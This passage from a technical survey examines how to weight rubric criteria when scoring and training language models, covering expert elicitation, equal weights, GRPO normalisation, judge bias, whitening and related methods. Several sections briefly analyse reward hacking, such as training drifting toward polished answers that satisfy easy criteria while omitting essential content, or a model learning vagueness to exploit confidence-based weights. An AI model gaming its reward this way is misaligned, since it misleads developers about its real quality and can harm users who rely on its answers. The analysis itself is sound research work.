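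If the shares look wrong, the author can ask the expert to weight the headings directly, with a worst and a best response described for each, and then divide each heading's share among its criteria. This is also much easier than comparing 32 swings at once. The expert should still see a few complete responses with their scores afterwards, because weights set level by level can also drift towards equal shares.

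Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen advise using more than one method. SMART and swing weighting combine well because they start from opposite ends of the importance ranking, so a criterion that gets similar weights from both is less likely to owe its weight to the starting number. Where the two methods disagree about a pair of criteria, a trade-off question about that pair is usually worth asking. Every question should state the worst and best levels of the criteria. The expert should also give the second set of answers without looking at the first, because Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen suspected that some of their participants reused the numbers from the method they had just finished.

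Experts often disagree, and averaging their weights is a poor way to settle it. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) shows that group averages tend towards equal weights, whatever the individuals think. If one expert gives safety 0.8 and explanation 0.2, and another gives the reverse, the average weights both equally, which neither expert would accept. Asking another expert to review only the criteria doesn't help much either. In *PRBench*, an independent expert marks each finished criterion "agree" or "disagree", which can catch an unclear requirement but is less likely to reveal a problem with how the weights combine.

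Finding the pairs of responses on which the disagreement matters is more useful than averaging the weights. Suppose one physician assigns 100 points to the dose, 50 to the explanation and 20 to the base deficit, and a colleague assigns 100, 80 and 30. For most pairs of responses, both sets of weights give the same ranking. They differ on whether a response with only the dose should beat one with only the explanation and the base deficit. The first physician values those two items at 70 points together, and the colleague values them at 110. Averaging would give 90 and settle the question in the first physician's favour without either physician knowing that they disagreed about it.

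Pöyhönen describes a method for groups in which people state a range for each weight instead of a single number, and narrow the ranges until one option is better for any weights within them. In an experiment on traffic planning, this helped groups structure their discussion. The two physicians could start with a range of 50 to 80 for the explanation, look at the two answers side by side and say why they prefer one. The colleague may be picturing a doctor who can look up the dose, while the first physician is picturing one who can't. In that case they agree about medicine and need to find out who will be asking the question.

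## Equal, assigned and learned weights compared

Getting good weights from an expert can take hours for a single rubric. The quickest alternative is to weight every criterion equally. In the 1970s several psychologists argued that this loses almost nothing, and one of them published a proof subtitled "It Don't Make No Nevermind". Recent experiments with language models have produced conflicting results. Better weights made no improvement in one experiment, but in another they raised agreement with people by more than six percentage points.

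### The case for equal weights

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared several ways of predicting an outcome from a few measurements. One outcome was how highly the psychology faculty at the University of Oregon would rate 111 graduate students some years after admission. The predictors were each student's test score, college grades and college selectivity. Human judges made some of the predictions. Others came from weighted sums whose weights were random (but with the right sign), equal, or fitted by regression to past cases. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome.

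| Outcome | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of an ellipse under a fixed formula | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not tested |

Equal weights beat the judges in every comparison, and they beat regression for the grades and the faculty ratings. Regression weights fit chance patterns in the sample as well as real ones. Dawes estimates that they need 15 to 20 cases per predictor to do better than equal weights on new cases, which means 105 to 140 rated responses for a seven-criterion rubric. Regression clearly beat equal weights for the diagnoses, where there were 861 patients and 11 test scores, or about 78 patients per score.

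The ellipses are a useful test because no weighted sum of their features gives their exact values. An experimenter assigned each ellipse the value ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k depend on its size, shape and greyness, so the three features interact. An equally weighted sum still correlated 0.97 with the true values, as well as a sum with the best possible weights did. This fits v. Winterfeldt and Fischer's remark that additive models approximate others well when more of each attribute is always better.

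Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, tried to prove that the result is general. He assumes k uncorrelated predictors, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, with correct weights distributed uniformly between 0.25 and 0.75. If every weight is set to 0.5, a weight that is off by γ reduces the explained variance in the outcome by γ². Wainer puts the expected total loss at k/96, but his integral omits the uniform density, which is 2 on this interval, so the expected loss is k/48. With three predictors, the corrected loss is still modest, at about 6% of the variance, when the correct weights would explain about 81%.

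Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth had also recommended equal weights in 1975, noting that these weights don't have to be estimated from data and aren't affected by outliers. They made an exception for samples large enough to show that the correct weights differ. Wainer makes no such exception, because he calculated that using equal weights loses little even when the correct weights are known.

### How far two sets of weights can disagree

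The argument for equal weights holds only if a higher score on each criterion is always better and the criteria are not negatively correlated across the responses being scored. A criterion that rewards citations fails the first condition, because adding a citation to a false claim can make the response worse.

Suppose two criteria, X and Y, have equal variance and a correlation of r. If one evaluator scores responses by X + 2Y and another by 2X + Y, the correlation between their totals is (4 + 5r)/(5 + 4r), which rises with r.

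| Correlation between the criteria | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two totals | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 | −1 |

Dawes gives a figure of 0.80 for uncorrelated criteria. The evaluators hardly disagree when good responses tend to do well on both criteria, but they can rank the same responses in opposite orders when doing better on one criterion means doing worse on the other.

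The same algebra works for longer rubrics. Suppose that k criteria vary equally and that every pair has the same correlation r. Let V be the standard deviation of the correct weights divided by their mean. An equally weighted total then has this correlation with the correct one:

ρ = 1 / √(1 + V²(1 − r) / (1 + (k − 1)r))

| Correct weights | r = −0.05 | r = 0 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 (the bicarbonate rubric) | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
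| 10 and four 1s | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| 10 and twelve 1s | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

If the published weights of the bicarbonate rubric were correct, replacing them with equal weights would change little. If one criterion matters ten times as much as each of the others, equal weights produce inaccurate scores unless the criteria are positively correlated. When the correlation between criteria (r) is zero or negative, adding criteria makes the scores less accurate, because the minor criteria together outweigh the important one. When r is 0.3, adding criteria makes the scores more accurate, because responses that meet the minor criteria usually meet the important one too.

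Two sets of weights can produce totals with a correlation close to 1 and still order a fair number of pairs differently. If the totals roughly follow a bell curve and have correlation ρ, the probability that the two sets order a random pair of responses differently is arccos(ρ)/π, or about 9% when the correlation is 0.96. That loss would seem trivial to a psychologist who measures correlations but large to a developer who counts correctly ordered pairs.

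### Dropping the importance labels

Gunjal and colleagues tested how much training benefits from importance labels. They trained the same model on several versions of their generated rubrics and scored each trained version on 1,000 HealthBench prompts.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| All criteria, with importance labels | 37.2% |
| All criteria, without importance labels | 38.8% |
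| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |

The labels made no useful difference. Gunjal and colleagues call the 1.6-point gap minimal, and it is too small to show that labels do harm. If the reward was a holistic score, as in their neighbouring experiment on who should write the rubrics, the judge saw the labels only as words and may have ignored them. In that case, the test provides little evidence about numerical weights.

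Keeping only the Essential criteria, which gives all the others a weight of zero, did worsen results. Choosing which criteria to include mattered more than choosing their weights. This fits Dawes's view that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find.

### Weights from pairwise comparisons

*Not All Criteria Matter* found larger gains from weighting. Its method, Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting, works out the weights from the prompt and the rubric before the judge scores any response:

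1. A language model compares every pair of criteria and says which is more important, or neither. It sees each pair twice, in both orders.
2. If both answers name the same criterion, that criterion counts as α times as important as the other, where α is a fixed number above 1. Otherwise the two count as equal.
3. A program puts the ratios into a table and computes the weights as its principal eigenvector, as in the analytic hierarchy process.
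4. If the consistency ratio is above a threshold, the model compares all the pairs again with its earlier answers and reasons in view. The program keeps the new table only if it is more consistent.

Suppose the model prefers criterion A to B, B to C and A to C, and α is 2. The weights are then 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20. They would be the same if A required a safe dose and C a friendly closing line, because the comparisons don't record how much more important A is. SMARTER also works from a ranking alone.

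The experiments covered six benchmarks in which people or answer keys had marked the better of two responses. Every method used the same criteria and the same verdicts, so only the weights differed. These are averages over the six benchmarks:

| Source of the weights | Share of pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 73.0% |
| Numbers assigned directly by a language model | 73.2% |
| Importance labels, as in Rubrics as Rewards | 74.5% |
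| Weights reduced for correlated criteria | 74.7% |
| Pairwise comparisons | 75.7% |

The largest gain the paper reports, 5.79%, is a relative increase, from 72.0% to 76.2% on prompts with precise instructions. The researchers chose α and the threshold separately for each benchmark, which slightly inflates the method's results, but every α of 2 or more that they tried beat the best rival on average over four benchmarks. Weights that a language model assigned directly were barely better than equal weights, and on two benchmarks they were worse. This matters because many rubric datasets get their weights this way.

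The researchers then used the weights to train three small models with GRPO on prompts from real conversations. The table shows how often each model's answers beat reference answers on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, after a correction for length.

| Model | Before training | Equal weights | Reduced for correlation | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 19.1% | 20.4% | 23.5% |
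| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1% | 33.8% | 36.5% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.1% | 43.7% | 45.8% | 46.4% |

For the smallest model, the better weights nearly tripled the improvement from training. However, GPT-4.1 both chose the weights and judged the final answers, so some of the gain may come from training the models to match GPT-4.1's particular preferences rather than what people value.

The comparisons also don't specify a range of performance for each criterion. The instructions require a larger loss of credit for failing a more important criterion, but they don't describe what failure looks like, and they forbid guessing at candidate answers. For the bicarbonate dose, they don't specify whether "failing" means 200 mEq or 780 mEq. A developer could add a worst and a best level to each criterion before asking for the comparison, which would be easy to test.

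The amount of computation required also limits the method. A rubric with 20 criteria needs 380 comparisons before any revision. In the experiments, GPT-4.1 read between 40,000 and 186,000 tokens (pieces of words) per prompt on average, though only once for each prompt.

### Learning weights from people's choices

Liang and colleagues inferred weights from the choices that retail practitioners had made between pairs of e-commerce texts. For each pair, let Δ be the list of differences between the preferred text's scores and the other text's scores. The program looks for weights w, none of them negative, that minimise

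sum over pairs of max(0, 1 − w·Δ)² + μ × (squared distance from w to the shared weights)

A pair adds nothing to the first term if the preferred text's weighted sum is at least 1 higher than the other's. The second term keeps the weights for a task close to those for its category, unless the task's own data justify different weights. A similar term keeps the category weights close to a single set for all tasks.

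| Weights | Agreement on new prompts, familiar tasks | Agreement on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 82.5% | 82.6% |
| One set for all tasks | 85.2% | 84.6% |
| One set per category | 87.1% | 84.8% |
| One set per task | 89.0% | not applicable |

Learned weights give a gain of about 2 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.0) even on a task for which nobody has supplied preferences. Most of the full gain of 6.4 points depends on data from the task itself. The full gain falls to 4.6 points when the test includes pairs on which the annotators disagreed.

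With few preferences, learning weights separately for each task is worse than not learning them at all:

| Preference pairs per task | Fitted to the task alone | Fitted with shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 78.5% | 84.0% |
| 21 | 80.4% | 85.4% |
| 52 | 84.0% | 86.6% |
| 105 | 86.0% | 87.3% |

Equal weights scored 82.5%, so learned weights needed between 21 and 52 pairs from a task to beat them. That is far fewer than Dawes recommends for regression, where 15 to 20 cases per predictor would mean about 225 to 300 pairs for a task with about 15 abilities. Ruling out negative weights probably helps, because a higher ability score then never lowers the total, and the program only has to learn how much each ability counts.

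The weights can be much less certain than the agreement figures suggest. For user reviews, the fitted weights gave style and language 63% of the total, but when Liang and colleagues resampled the prompts, the 95% interval ran from 0% to 73%. User reviews are an extreme case, with only one task in the category. Still, very different weights can fit the same preferences almost equally well. Dawes, borrowing a phrase from Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards, calls this a "flat maximum". It helps anyone who only wants a ranking, but a developer who trains on the weights has more reason to worry, because two sets of weights that agree on existing texts may reward quite different new ones.

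### Weighting by the judge's certainty

In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give more weight to the verdicts a judge is surer of. They put each criterion to the judge in six different wordings and take the majority verdict. They then use about 2,000 verdicts whose correct answers they know to convert the level of agreement into a weight. Across three judges and five benchmarks, these weights raised the share of pairs ordered correctly by 1.5 to 13.4 percentage points over equal weights. A Qwen3 model trained with them won 76.5% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, against 61.9% with equal weights.

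These weights measure how easy a criterion is to judge, so an important but subtle criterion can count for less than a trivial one. A model could also learn to be vague wherever it would otherwise fail, because Pan and colleagues rescale the weights to add up to 1 separately for each response. Suppose a response meets one of two criteria. If the judge is sure of both verdicts, the response scores 0.50. If the response is so vague about the other criterion that the failed verdict gets only a fifth as much weight as the passed one, it scores 1/1.2, or 0.83. Developers could avoid this by keeping the evaluator's weights and using the judge's uncertainty to decide which verdicts a person should check.

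### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics that a strong model wrote with access to a reference answer, and most of the criteria concern substance. In such a rubric, label weights between 0.3 and 1.0 don't differ much from equal weights. *Not All Criteria Matter* addresses rubrics in which a heading and a friendly closing can together count for more than the right answer. Its largest gain came on prompts with precise instructions, where a response can be good in every other way but break the one rule that decides the comparison.

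Overlap between criteria explains another part of the gain from pairwise comparisons. Reducing the weights of correlated criteria achieved well over half of that gain without using any information about importance. The comparisons also correct for overlap, because the model is instructed to rank duplicates and vague umbrella criteria below specific ones. A team that has already merged its duplicates should therefore expect a smaller gain from either method.

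Weights can't improve accuracy much if the criteria are poor. Pan and colleagues replaced the human-checked criteria of one benchmark with criteria generated by a language model, and the accuracy of equal weights fell from 79.1% to 53.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Their own weights raised it only to 55.1%. An author with limited time to improve such a rubric should work on the criteria rather than the weights.

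Weights also look more important when the outcome measure is the number of correctly ordered pairs than when it is a correlation. Several of the benchmarks deliberately include pairs with subtle differences or misleading style, where one response tends to score higher on some criteria and lower on others. HealthBench scores are averages over many criteria and prompts, so changing the weights may barely affect them.

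### Ranking answers and training on them

Dawes answered critics of his correlations by pointing out that most social choices mean picking the best from a set of alternatives, which only requires a good ranking. But a model in training does something close to rewriting itself after each update of the formula, which applicants to a graduate school don't do.

Suppose a tenant asks how to contest an eviction notice. A lawyer gives a weight of 6 to stating the correct deadline for a reply, and 1 each to four extras: naming the form, suggesting copies of all letters, mentioning legal aid and keeping a calm tone. The first four answers in the table are typical of the model before training, and the fifth appears later.

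| Answer | Meets | Equal weights | Lawyer's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Deadline and four extras | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Good | Deadline and two extras | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Weak | One extra | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Useless | Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Polished | Four extras, no deadline | 0.80 | 0.40 |

On the first four answers, the two sets of weights give the same ranking and produce scores that correlate at 0.97. Someone who tested equal weights on these answers would reasonably decide that the lawyer's time was not worth paying for.

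The extras are easy to learn because they suit almost any legal question. The deadline is harder because it depends on the place and the type of notice. Training therefore makes the polished answer more common. Suppose a group has four answers, of which two are good, one is polished and one is weak. Under equal weights the average score is 0.55, which gives the polished answer an advantage of +0.25 and each good answer only +0.05. Under the lawyer's weights the average is 0.525, which gives the polished answer an advantage of about −0.13 and each good answer about +0.28. Equal weights therefore push the model most strongly towards the polished answer, which could lose the tenant the case.

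The choice of rubric weights tends to matter more as training progresses. Early on, the model can often improve on several criteria at once, so the choice makes little difference. Once the easy improvements run out, a gain on one criterion is more likely to lower the score on another. Scores on the criteria can then become negatively correlated, which is when two sets of weights give the most different results.

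One of the best-known successes of equal weights shows the same limit. In the 1970s the Denver police needed a new bullet, and policymakers could not agree on how to weigh its power to stop an attacker against the risk of serious injury and the danger to bystanders. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman proposed equal weights, which led to a bullet that stopped attackers better than the standard one and was less likely to injure. But Dawes notes that all but eight of the available bullets were inferior to some other bullet on both stopping power and harm, and that any weighting rule would have chosen one of those eight. Equal weights were enough to avoid a bad bullet, but which of the eight was best still depended on how much more injury the city would accept for more stopping power.

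A developer can test for this problem before training by writing a few answers like the polished one that each meet the easy criteria but miss a hard one. If the expert's weights rank these answers differently against ordinary good ones than equal weights do, the expert's weights are worth the cost.

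## How the training algorithm changes the weights

Even if an expert gives a safe dose five times the weight of plain language, the training algorithm doesn't apply that ratio directly. GRPO uses the differences in score between responses to the same prompt, so a criterion affects an update only if it makes those scores differ.

Test developers know that a score's weight in a formula can differ from its influence on the result. The ACT, an American college admissions test, long reported a composite score that was the plain average of four subject scores, so the four weights were equal. In a 1970 review, Marilyn Wang and Julian Stanley called the weights in such a formula *nominal weights*. But if students' scores vary twice as much in maths as in reading, maths has more influence on who gets the highest composite. That influence is the subject's *effective weight*.

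### A criterion's share of the variance

One way to measure a criterion's effective weight is by its share of the variance in the total. Let T = w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ be the points a response earns. Across the responses in a group, the variance of T splits into one term per criterion:

Var(T) = w₁Cov(c₁, T) + … + wₖCov(cₖ, T)

The covariance Cov(cⱼ, T) measures how far meeting criterion j goes with a high total. Dividing each term by Var(T) gives shares that add up to 1:

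share of criterion j = wⱼCov(cⱼ, T) / Var(T)

If the criteria are uncorrelated, criterion j's share of the variance in the rubric score is proportional to wⱼ²pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), where wⱼ is the criterion's weight and pⱼ is the fraction of responses that meet it. The factor pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) is largest when half of the responses meet the criterion, and zero when all or none do.

If responses tend to meet two criteria together, each criterion has a larger share of the weighted sum's variance than it would have alone. This overlap can account for much of that variance. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to call software tools, with rewards for accuracy, format, length and structure. They estimate that overlap between the rewards accounted for 34% of the variance with two rewards and 57% with four.

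### Eight answers without a safe dose

Suppose a short rubric gives 5 points for a safe dose and 1 for plain language, and the model writes eight answers per prompt. The table shows three possible groups of answers. The second-to-last column shows the advantage calculated by only subtracting the group's average reward. The last column shows the advantage under the original GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

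| Group | Answers | Reward | Advantage, subtraction only | Advantage, after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: nobody gives a safe dose | 4 in plain language | 0.17 | +0.08 | +1.00 |
| | 4 not in plain language | 0.00 | −0.08 | −1.00 |
| B: all use plain language | 4 with a safe dose | 1.00 | +0.42 | +1.00 |
| | 4 without | 0.17 | −0.42 | −1.00 |
| C: one safe dose | 1 with a safe dose only | 0.83 | +0.65 | +2.52 |
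| | 4 in plain language only | 0.17 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| | 3 with neither | 0.00 | −0.19 | −0.73 |

In group A, only plain language varies, so it supplies the whole training signal, even though its nominal weight is 1 and the dose criterion's is 5. Dividing by the standard deviation then scales this signal up, so the model learns plain language from group A as strongly as it learns the safe dose from group B. Raising the dose criterion's weight to 50 would not change the advantages after this division in either group, because the weight cancels when only one criterion varies.

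In group C, the only answer with a safe dose is enough to make the dose criterion account for 103% of the variance and plain language for −3%. The share for plain language is negative because that answer happens not to use plain language, so answers in plain language score slightly below average.

Yazdani and colleagues found that between 52% and 81% of criteria, depending on the dataset and model, received the same verdict for every response in a group. This is especially likely for hard criteria. If a model gives a safe dose in 5% of its answers, 66% of groups of eight answers will contain no safe dose. With sixteen answers per group, that falls to 44%.

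With plain subtraction, the average update over many groups follows the nominal weights, so a zero share in one group is not an error in itself. When no answer gives a safe dose, there is nothing to reinforce, and when one does, it earns the full 5 points. After division by the standard deviation, the average update no longer follows the weights. Suppose that only the dose varies in 20 groups out of 100, only plain language varies in the other 80, and half the answers in each group meet the criterion that varies. Under plain subtraction, the dose contributes 20 × 5 = 100 units of signal and plain language contributes 80 × 1 = 80. After division, they contribute 20 and 80.

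The simplest remedy is to leave out the division, as Mehta and Chen did. Shen and colleagues did the same in their rubric experiments by using a variant called Dr. GRPO. Another variant, GDPO, standardises each reward separately within the group, adds the results using the nominal weights, and rescales the totals over the whole batch of prompts. If each criterion counts as a separate reward, this preserves the 5-to-1 ratio between groups B and A. However, it also enlarges trivial differences. In the experiments by Olaleye and colleagues, the length reward for successful answers ranged only from 0.61 to about 0.76, yet GDPO would give it the same spread as a yes-or-no verdict. Olaleye and colleagues suggest that this may make the model train on noise.

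If every response in a group fails a criterion, that criterion provides no training signal under any of these formulas. This happens less often in larger groups. Scoring the criterion in graded levels can also help, because answers that all miss the target dose can then receive different scores.

### Weights that the judge adds

The judge also changes the weights. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's *reward gain* as the judge's average score for responses that truly meet the criterion minus its average score for those that don't. If criterion k has nominal weight wₖ and gain Δₖ, meeting it raises the reward by wₖΔₖ on average.

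With yes-or-no verdicts, a perfect judge has a gain of 1. If a judge recognises 80% of safe doses but also credits 20% of unsafe ones, the gain is 0.6, and a nominal weight of 5 acts like a weight of 3. If the same judge makes no mistakes on a plain-language criterion with a weight of 1, the ratio between the two effective weights is 3:1 instead of the nominal 5:1.

The gains can differ even more when the judge returns a continuous score. Fan and colleagues use the judge's log probability of "yes" minus its log probability of "no", a common measure of confidence. With the small model Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains averaged 22 on this scale, with a standard deviation of about 9. A criterion whose gain is one standard deviation above the average therefore counts about 2.4 times as much as one whose gain is one standard deviation below it.

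To find out when this matters, Fan and colleagues split the difference in reward between any two responses into three parts:

- The *base signal* is the difference that would remain if every criterion had the average gain. It depends only on how many more criteria one response meets.
- The *imbalance term* compares the gains of the criteria that only one of the two responses meets.
- The *residual* is the rest, which comes from the judge scoring some responses higher or lower than is typical for a met or unmet criterion.

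Suppose three equally weighted criteria have gains of 24, 11 and 10. Response A meets only the last two, response B meets only the first, and the judge gives 0 for an unmet criterion. The average gain is 15, so the base signal favours A by 15/3 = 5. The imbalance term is [(11 − 15) + (10 − 15) − (24 − 15)]/3 = −6. B therefore scores 1 higher despite meeting fewer criteria, because the judge is especially confident about the one it does meet.

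To correct for unequal gains, Fan and colleagues rescaled every criterion so that all gains were equal, and the results got worse. They used the true labels, which a developer would not normally have. On one dataset, the share of groups that the reward ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. Rescaling divides each score by its gain, so it enlarges errors most on the criteria that the judge can barely assess. For example, a typical error of 4 points becomes 0.1 when divided by a gain of 40, but 1 when divided by a gain of 4.

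Their remedy is to limit extreme scores. For each group of responses, a program pools the scores on all criteria, splits them into a low and a high cluster, and finds the median of each. It then replaces any score outside the range between the two medians with the nearer median. In the example above, the medians are 0 and 11, so B's score of 24 becomes 11 and A wins. With Mistral-7B as the judge, this raised the share of perfectly ranked groups from 75.30% to 77.22%. With the stronger Qwen3.6-27B as the judge and no limit on scores, the share was 84.89%.

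Clipping made a larger difference in training. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on writing prompts with 31 or 32 criteria each, using three random seeds per reward. The untrained model scored 43.3 on WritingBench. Training raised this to 45.8 with the raw scores, 48.5 with the judge's probabilities, and 52.2 with the clipped scores. They didn't train a model on plain yes-or-no verdicts, which most training rubrics use.

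Fan and colleagues define the true ranking of responses by the number of criteria each one meets, so the ranking tests measure how faithfully a noisy judge's scores reproduce an unweighted sum. They can't show whether that sum ranks responses correctly. In the eviction example, the polished answer meets four criteria and the good answer three, so a formula that ranked the good answer higher, as the lawyer did, would count as wrong. Replacing equal weights with the dataset's official importance weights lowered the share of perfectly ranked groups in four of ten comparisons and left it unchanged in two. Fan and colleagues conclude that importance is unreliable as a weight, but this result is weak evidence against expert weights, because importance weights have little chance of helping when the true ranking is defined without regard to importance.

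### Indicators and parts of value

Several methods set the weights partly or entirely from the pattern of verdicts. Whether this is reasonable depends on how the criteria relate to the value of a response.

Some criteria are *indicators* of a single skill, like the questions in a maths exam. Each question matters only as evidence of that skill. If everyone fails a question, it doesn't help the examiner tell who is better, but if strong students pass it and weak ones fail, it deserves a lot of weight. Other criteria are separate *parts of value*. Someone buying a house values a sound roof and a quiet street in themselves, not just as evidence of some hidden quality. If every house on the market has a bad roof, the roof can't help the buyer choose, but a sound one would still be worth as much as before.

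The distinction also determines how to treat correlated criteria. Shen and colleagues compare overlapping criteria to two blood tests, CRP and ESR, that both detect inflammation. A doctor should not count two high results as independent evidence. But if a patient has pain and poor sleep, which also tend to occur together, relieving both is better than relieving only one.

| Pattern in the verdicts | If the criteria are indicators | If they are parts of value |
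|---|---|---|
| A criterion separates responses well | Give it more weight | Keep its weight |
| Every response fails a criterion | It provides no information | It is as valuable as before |
| Two criteria are correlated | Reduce their weights | Keep their weights, unless they reward the same thing |

Many rubrics contain both criteria that indicate a skill and criteria that are valuable in themselves. In the bicarbonate rubric, showing the calculation and using the patient's blood values largely indicate competent arithmetic, while recommending a safe dose is valuable in itself.

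### Rubric Response Theory

Rubric Response Theory, the method from educational testing that Yazdani and colleagues adapted, treats all the criteria as indicators. It assumes that each response has a single quality z, and that the probability of meeting criterion j is

Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number into a probability. The *difficulty* bⱼ is the quality at which a response has an even chance of meeting the criterion, and the *discrimination* aⱼ determines how sharply that chance rises with quality. A small network predicts aⱼ and bⱼ from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and training updates its predictions as new verdicts come in. The reward is calculated without the rubric's weights, as the value of z that best fits all of a response's verdicts, assuming that quality is normally distributed around zero.

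An invented example shows what can go wrong when a criterion is valuable in itself. Each criterion has a discrimination of 1, and quality has a standard deviation of 1.

| Criterion | Nominal weight | Difficulty | Answer without a dose | Answer without headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses headings | 1 | −1 | met | missed |
| Applies the formula | 5 | 0 | met | met |
| Gives a safe dose | 5 | 1 | missed | met |
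| Weighted sum | | | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Estimated quality | | | 0.34 | 0.25 |

Both answers meet two criteria, but the method ranks the one without a safe dose higher. In this model, failing an easy criterion is strong evidence of low quality, much as an examiner might suspect that a student who fails the easy questions guessed the hard one. That inference is irrelevant to a patient who needs the dose.

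Yazdani and colleagues suggest that rubrics with explicit trade-offs may need more than one quality. In their data, one quality explained 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria. This is a good fit, but it shows only that responses tend to meet the criteria together, which can also happen when the criteria measure separate parts of value.

In the main experiment, Qwen3.5-4B trained with the method earned an average of 75.5% of the available points over four datasets, compared with 73.8% when trained on the weighted sum. The method scored higher even though the evaluation used the nominal weights, which the method did not use in training. Part of the reason may be that it produces fewer ties, so more pairs of responses provide a signal. With two other models, the share of criteria met was almost the same as with ordinary training. Yazdani and colleagues ran each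 condition only once.

### Whitening and reversed signs

Whitening corrects for correlation instead of difficulty. Shen and colleagues multiplied equal weights by Σ^(−1/2), which they chose to limit the probability that the combined vote is wrong. Like the indicator view, their method assumes that one response in each pair is truly better and that every criterion is a noisy vote on which one it is. The verdicts show how correlated the votes are but not how accurate each one is, so the method also assumes that no criterion is known to be more informative than another once the correlation is removed.

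The whitened weights also did better in training. With the same criteria, Qwen3-4B scored 82.8% on BiGGen Bench, a benchmark of general abilities, when trained with whitened weights and 81.3% with equal weights. Llama3.1-8B scored 71.1% with whitened weights and 68.6% with equal weights. Both models scored slightly lower with weights assigned by a language model than with equal weights.

Whitening becomes risky when the weights are unequal. Olaleye and colleagues standardise each reward and multiply the scores by Σ^(−1/2) before applying the developer's weights. They prove that with two rewards weighted a and b, where a is larger, the smaller weight turns negative if the correlation between the rewards exceeds

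2ab / (a² + b²)

For weights of 5 and 1, whitening makes the smaller weight negative when the correlation exceeds 10/26, or about 0.38. At a correlation of 0.5, the weights become 5.28 and −0.38. An answer with a safe dose would then score lower for using plain language, even though the developer gave plain language a positive weight. If the two weights are equal, neither can become negative.

Olaleye and colleagues trained a model on school maths problems, with a weight of 1 for a correct answer and 0.3 for the requested format. A response received the format reward only if its answer was correct, so the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98 early in training. Over 500 steps, accuracy kept rising, but the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 because the model learned to give correct answers in the wrong format.

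Olaleye and colleagues say that the need for a correction depends on what the weights mean. If a developer sets the weights by how much each reward is worth, correlated rewards need no correction. Whitening is appropriate only if the weights are meant for the uncorrelated components left after separating out the shared variation. Few rubric authors could identify those components or say how much they value each one. The experiments also give little reason to use whitening. On the tool-calling task, it raised the reward during training with both three and four rewards, but accuracy on new prompts was no better with three and about 3 percentage points lower with four. The whitened runs also used a different normalisation, so whitening may not have caused either result.

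### MatrixReward

*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines discrimination, correlation and stated importance. A judge compares every pair of responses in a group on each criterion, and a program records how often each response wins. The program rescales the win rates on each criterion to run from 0 to 1, then gives more weight to criteria with a larger spread and less to those that correlate with others. If all responses tie on a criterion, its data-derived weight is zero. The program then blends these weights with the rubric's importance weights, in proportions it recalculates for each group. The reward is a measure of distance rather than a weighted sum. It is higher the closer a response is to an imaginary one with the group's best result on every criterion, and the farther it is from one with the worst result on every criterion.

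Keeping the importance weights partly protects the most important criteria. In group C, where one answer gives a safe dose and four use plain language, the data alone would weight the dose at 0.40 and plain language at 0.60, because scores vary more when the group splits evenly than when only one answer succeeds. The rubric's weights are 0.83 and 0.17, and blending the two sets gives 0.70 and 0.30. The dose still counts most, but it counts for less than it does in the rubric, even though the model has finally produced a safe dose to learn from.

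A Qwen3-8B model trained with the full method averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks of open-ended tasks. Trained with importance weights alone, it averaged 60.2, so the data-derived weights added almost 3 points. A single judge model scores general response quality on these benchmarks, which suits the indicator view. The benchmarks would probably not show that a rare but essential criterion had lost weight.

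Results are mixed for POW3R, a related method by Tyagi and colleagues that keeps the weighted sum but raises the weights of criteria whose verdicts vary most within the group. In the comparison by Yazdani and colleagues, it beat ordinary training by 0.9 points on rubrics like those used in training. On the *MatrixReward* benchmarks, it did worse by 1.8 points. *Rubric Dropout* tested it on a different medical benchmark with a stronger judge than the one used in training, and it scored 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training. A possible explanation is that verdicts often vary because the model is partway through learning a trick that satisfies the criteria, so raising the weights of those criteria would make it learn the trick faster.

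### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* takes the opposite approach. At each step, its program drops a random fraction f of the criteria and scores the whole group on the rest. Every criterion is equally likely to stay, so before division by the standard deviation, the average advantage keeps the proportions that the nominal weights set. What changes is the amount of noise. If the program drops each criterion independently, the variance that this adds to a response's advantage is proportional to

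f(1 − f) × (w₁²d₁² + … + wₖ²dₖ²)

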